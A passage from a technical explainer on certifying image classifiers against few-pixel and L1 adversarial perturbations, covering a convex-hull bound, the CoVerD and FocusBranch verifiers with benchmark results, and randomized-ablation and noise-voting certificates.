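The rescaled L1 constraint gives a much weaker bound even though it defines a set of almost the same volume. For an image with 784 pixels and a budget of five, less than one part in $10^{73}$ of this set lies outside the box, but including that region can make the worst drop up to five times as large. This is because a linear function reaches its extremes at the corners, which take up almost no volume.

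### What the hull gains in practice

The exact bound is rarely enough by itself. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested it with a one-pixel budget on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. An exact verifier had already determined which images were robust. The bound certified 94 of 97 robust images on a fully connected MNIST network, but between 0 and 57 of the 93 to 95 robust images on each of four convolutional MNIST networks. It certified none on two Fashion-MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network, although each had 61 to 83 robust images. Since the bound is exact for linear functions, the failures come from replacing the ReLUs with straight lines.

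The new bound is more useful inside a verifier that splits the problem. CoVerD, a verifier from 2024, covers all sets of k pixels with larger groups and splits any group it cannot certify into smaller ones. The original version allowed every pixel in a group to change at once. With the new bound, at most k pixels in a group may change, so CoVerD can certify larger groups and needs fewer groups.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the two versions on the largest pixel budget previously tested for each network. The new bound made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. Verification was sometimes slower with the new bound, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes.

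### How FocusBranch splits the problem

A group-based verifier needs a group that contains all k changed pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) loosens this requirement. Each subproblem has a focus set of pixels and a level l, and allows at most k − l changed pixels outside the focus set. At level 0, with an empty focus set, the subproblem is the whole L0 set. At level k, all changes must lie in the focus set, as in CoVerD.

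FocusBranch can split a subproblem by covering the focus set with smaller groups, or by adding one pixel that the attacker must use and raising the level by one. The second split covers every possible attack because, if we count an unchanged pixel as a change of size zero, we can assume that the attacker always uses exactly k pixels.

Suppose the three possible drops are still 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 and the budget is still two pixels, but the linear function starts at 1.55. The full L0 set allows a drop of 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, so the bound fails. If the attacker must use the first pixel, the largest drop is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, and the bound certifies this subproblem. After one more split, only the pair of the second and third pixels remains. Most subproblems are easy because they force the attacker to change a pixel that has little effect. In a network, the linear bounds on the ReLUs also tighten as the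 subproblems shrink.

When no further split is possible, FocusBranch passes the remaining set of k pixels to an exact solver. Before starting, FocusBranch samples subproblems at each level to estimate how often the bound will succeed and how long it will take, then chooses the starting level with the shortest estimated running time.

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks with a time limit of 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. They first excluded images on which an attack had succeeded. The table compares FocusBranch with CoVerD using Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's bound.

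| Pixels | Remaining images | FocusBranch | CoVerD with the new bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The tests at five and six pixels covered 11 of the networks, with 100 images each. Together, attacks and certificates show that the average robust accuracy of these networks is between 58% and 67% at five pixels and between 33% and 59% at six.

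The improvement comes partly from better splitting and partly from processing subproblems in batches, which FocusBranch can do and CoVerD cannot. Deng and colleagues attribute the gains on convolutional networks to batching. The new splits matter more on fully connected networks. On one of them, at five pixels, FocusBranch certified 61 of 70 images, compared with 49 when it could only force additional pixels and 56 when it could only divide the focus set into groups.

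These certificates also cover much smaller budgets and networks than those used in attack research. The only CIFAR-10 network had 4,852 neurons, and FocusBranch certified four of the five remaining images at a budget of three pixels. Attacks on CIFAR-10 usually have a budget of 20 pixels and target much larger networks.

### Certificates from random voting

Another way to get a certificate is to change how the classifier makes its prediction. In 2020, Levine and Feizi introduced randomized ablation to defend against sparse attacks. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with only a few randomly chosen pixels visible, and the final prediction is the most common label.

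An attacker who changes k pixels can affect only the copies in which at least one of them is visible. If each copy shows m of d pixels, the expected share of affected copies is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-k}{m} \Big/ \binom{d}{m}.$$

With 50 of 1,024 pixels visible and five changed, Δ is 22%. If the correct class wins more than 72% of the votes, it keeps a majority after any five-pixel attack. With 14 changed pixels, Δ exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. To certify against 20 changed pixels, each copy can show at most 34 pixels, and the classifier must get almost every copy right.

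The argument does not depend on the network's architecture, so it applies to networks that are too large for FocusBranch. However, the certificate covers the voting system, not the network on its own. The vote shares are estimated from a random sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Deng and colleagues describe ablation certificates as strong but note that each prediction requires much more computation.

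Voting can also certify an L1 budget if the copies contain random noise instead of hidden pixels. Suppose the noise on each coordinate is uniform between −a and a. Changing a coordinate by $|\delta_i|$ shifts the range of its noisy values by that amount, so at most a share $|\delta_i|/(2a)$ of the copies falls outside the original range. These shares add up over the coordinates, so a perturbation of L1 norm ε affects at most a share ε/(2a) of the copies. If the correct class wins a share p of the votes, the certificate covers every L1 budget below 2a(p − ½).

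With a unanimous vote, noise of ±a certifies an L1 budget of a, so certifying ε = 12 requires noise of at least ±12 on coordinates that range from 0 to 1. Accounting for the pixel limits lowers the requirement only to about ±9. Noise that strong would hide most of the image, so for CIFAR-10 this simple certificate is practical only for much smaller L1 budgets.

The worst case for the noise certificate is a corner of the L1 ball. If ε/(2a) is one half, changing a single coordinate by ε affects 50% of the noisy copies, while spreading the same total change evenly over 3,072 coordinates affects about 39%. These figures hold for any network because they depend only on how much the noise distributions overlap.
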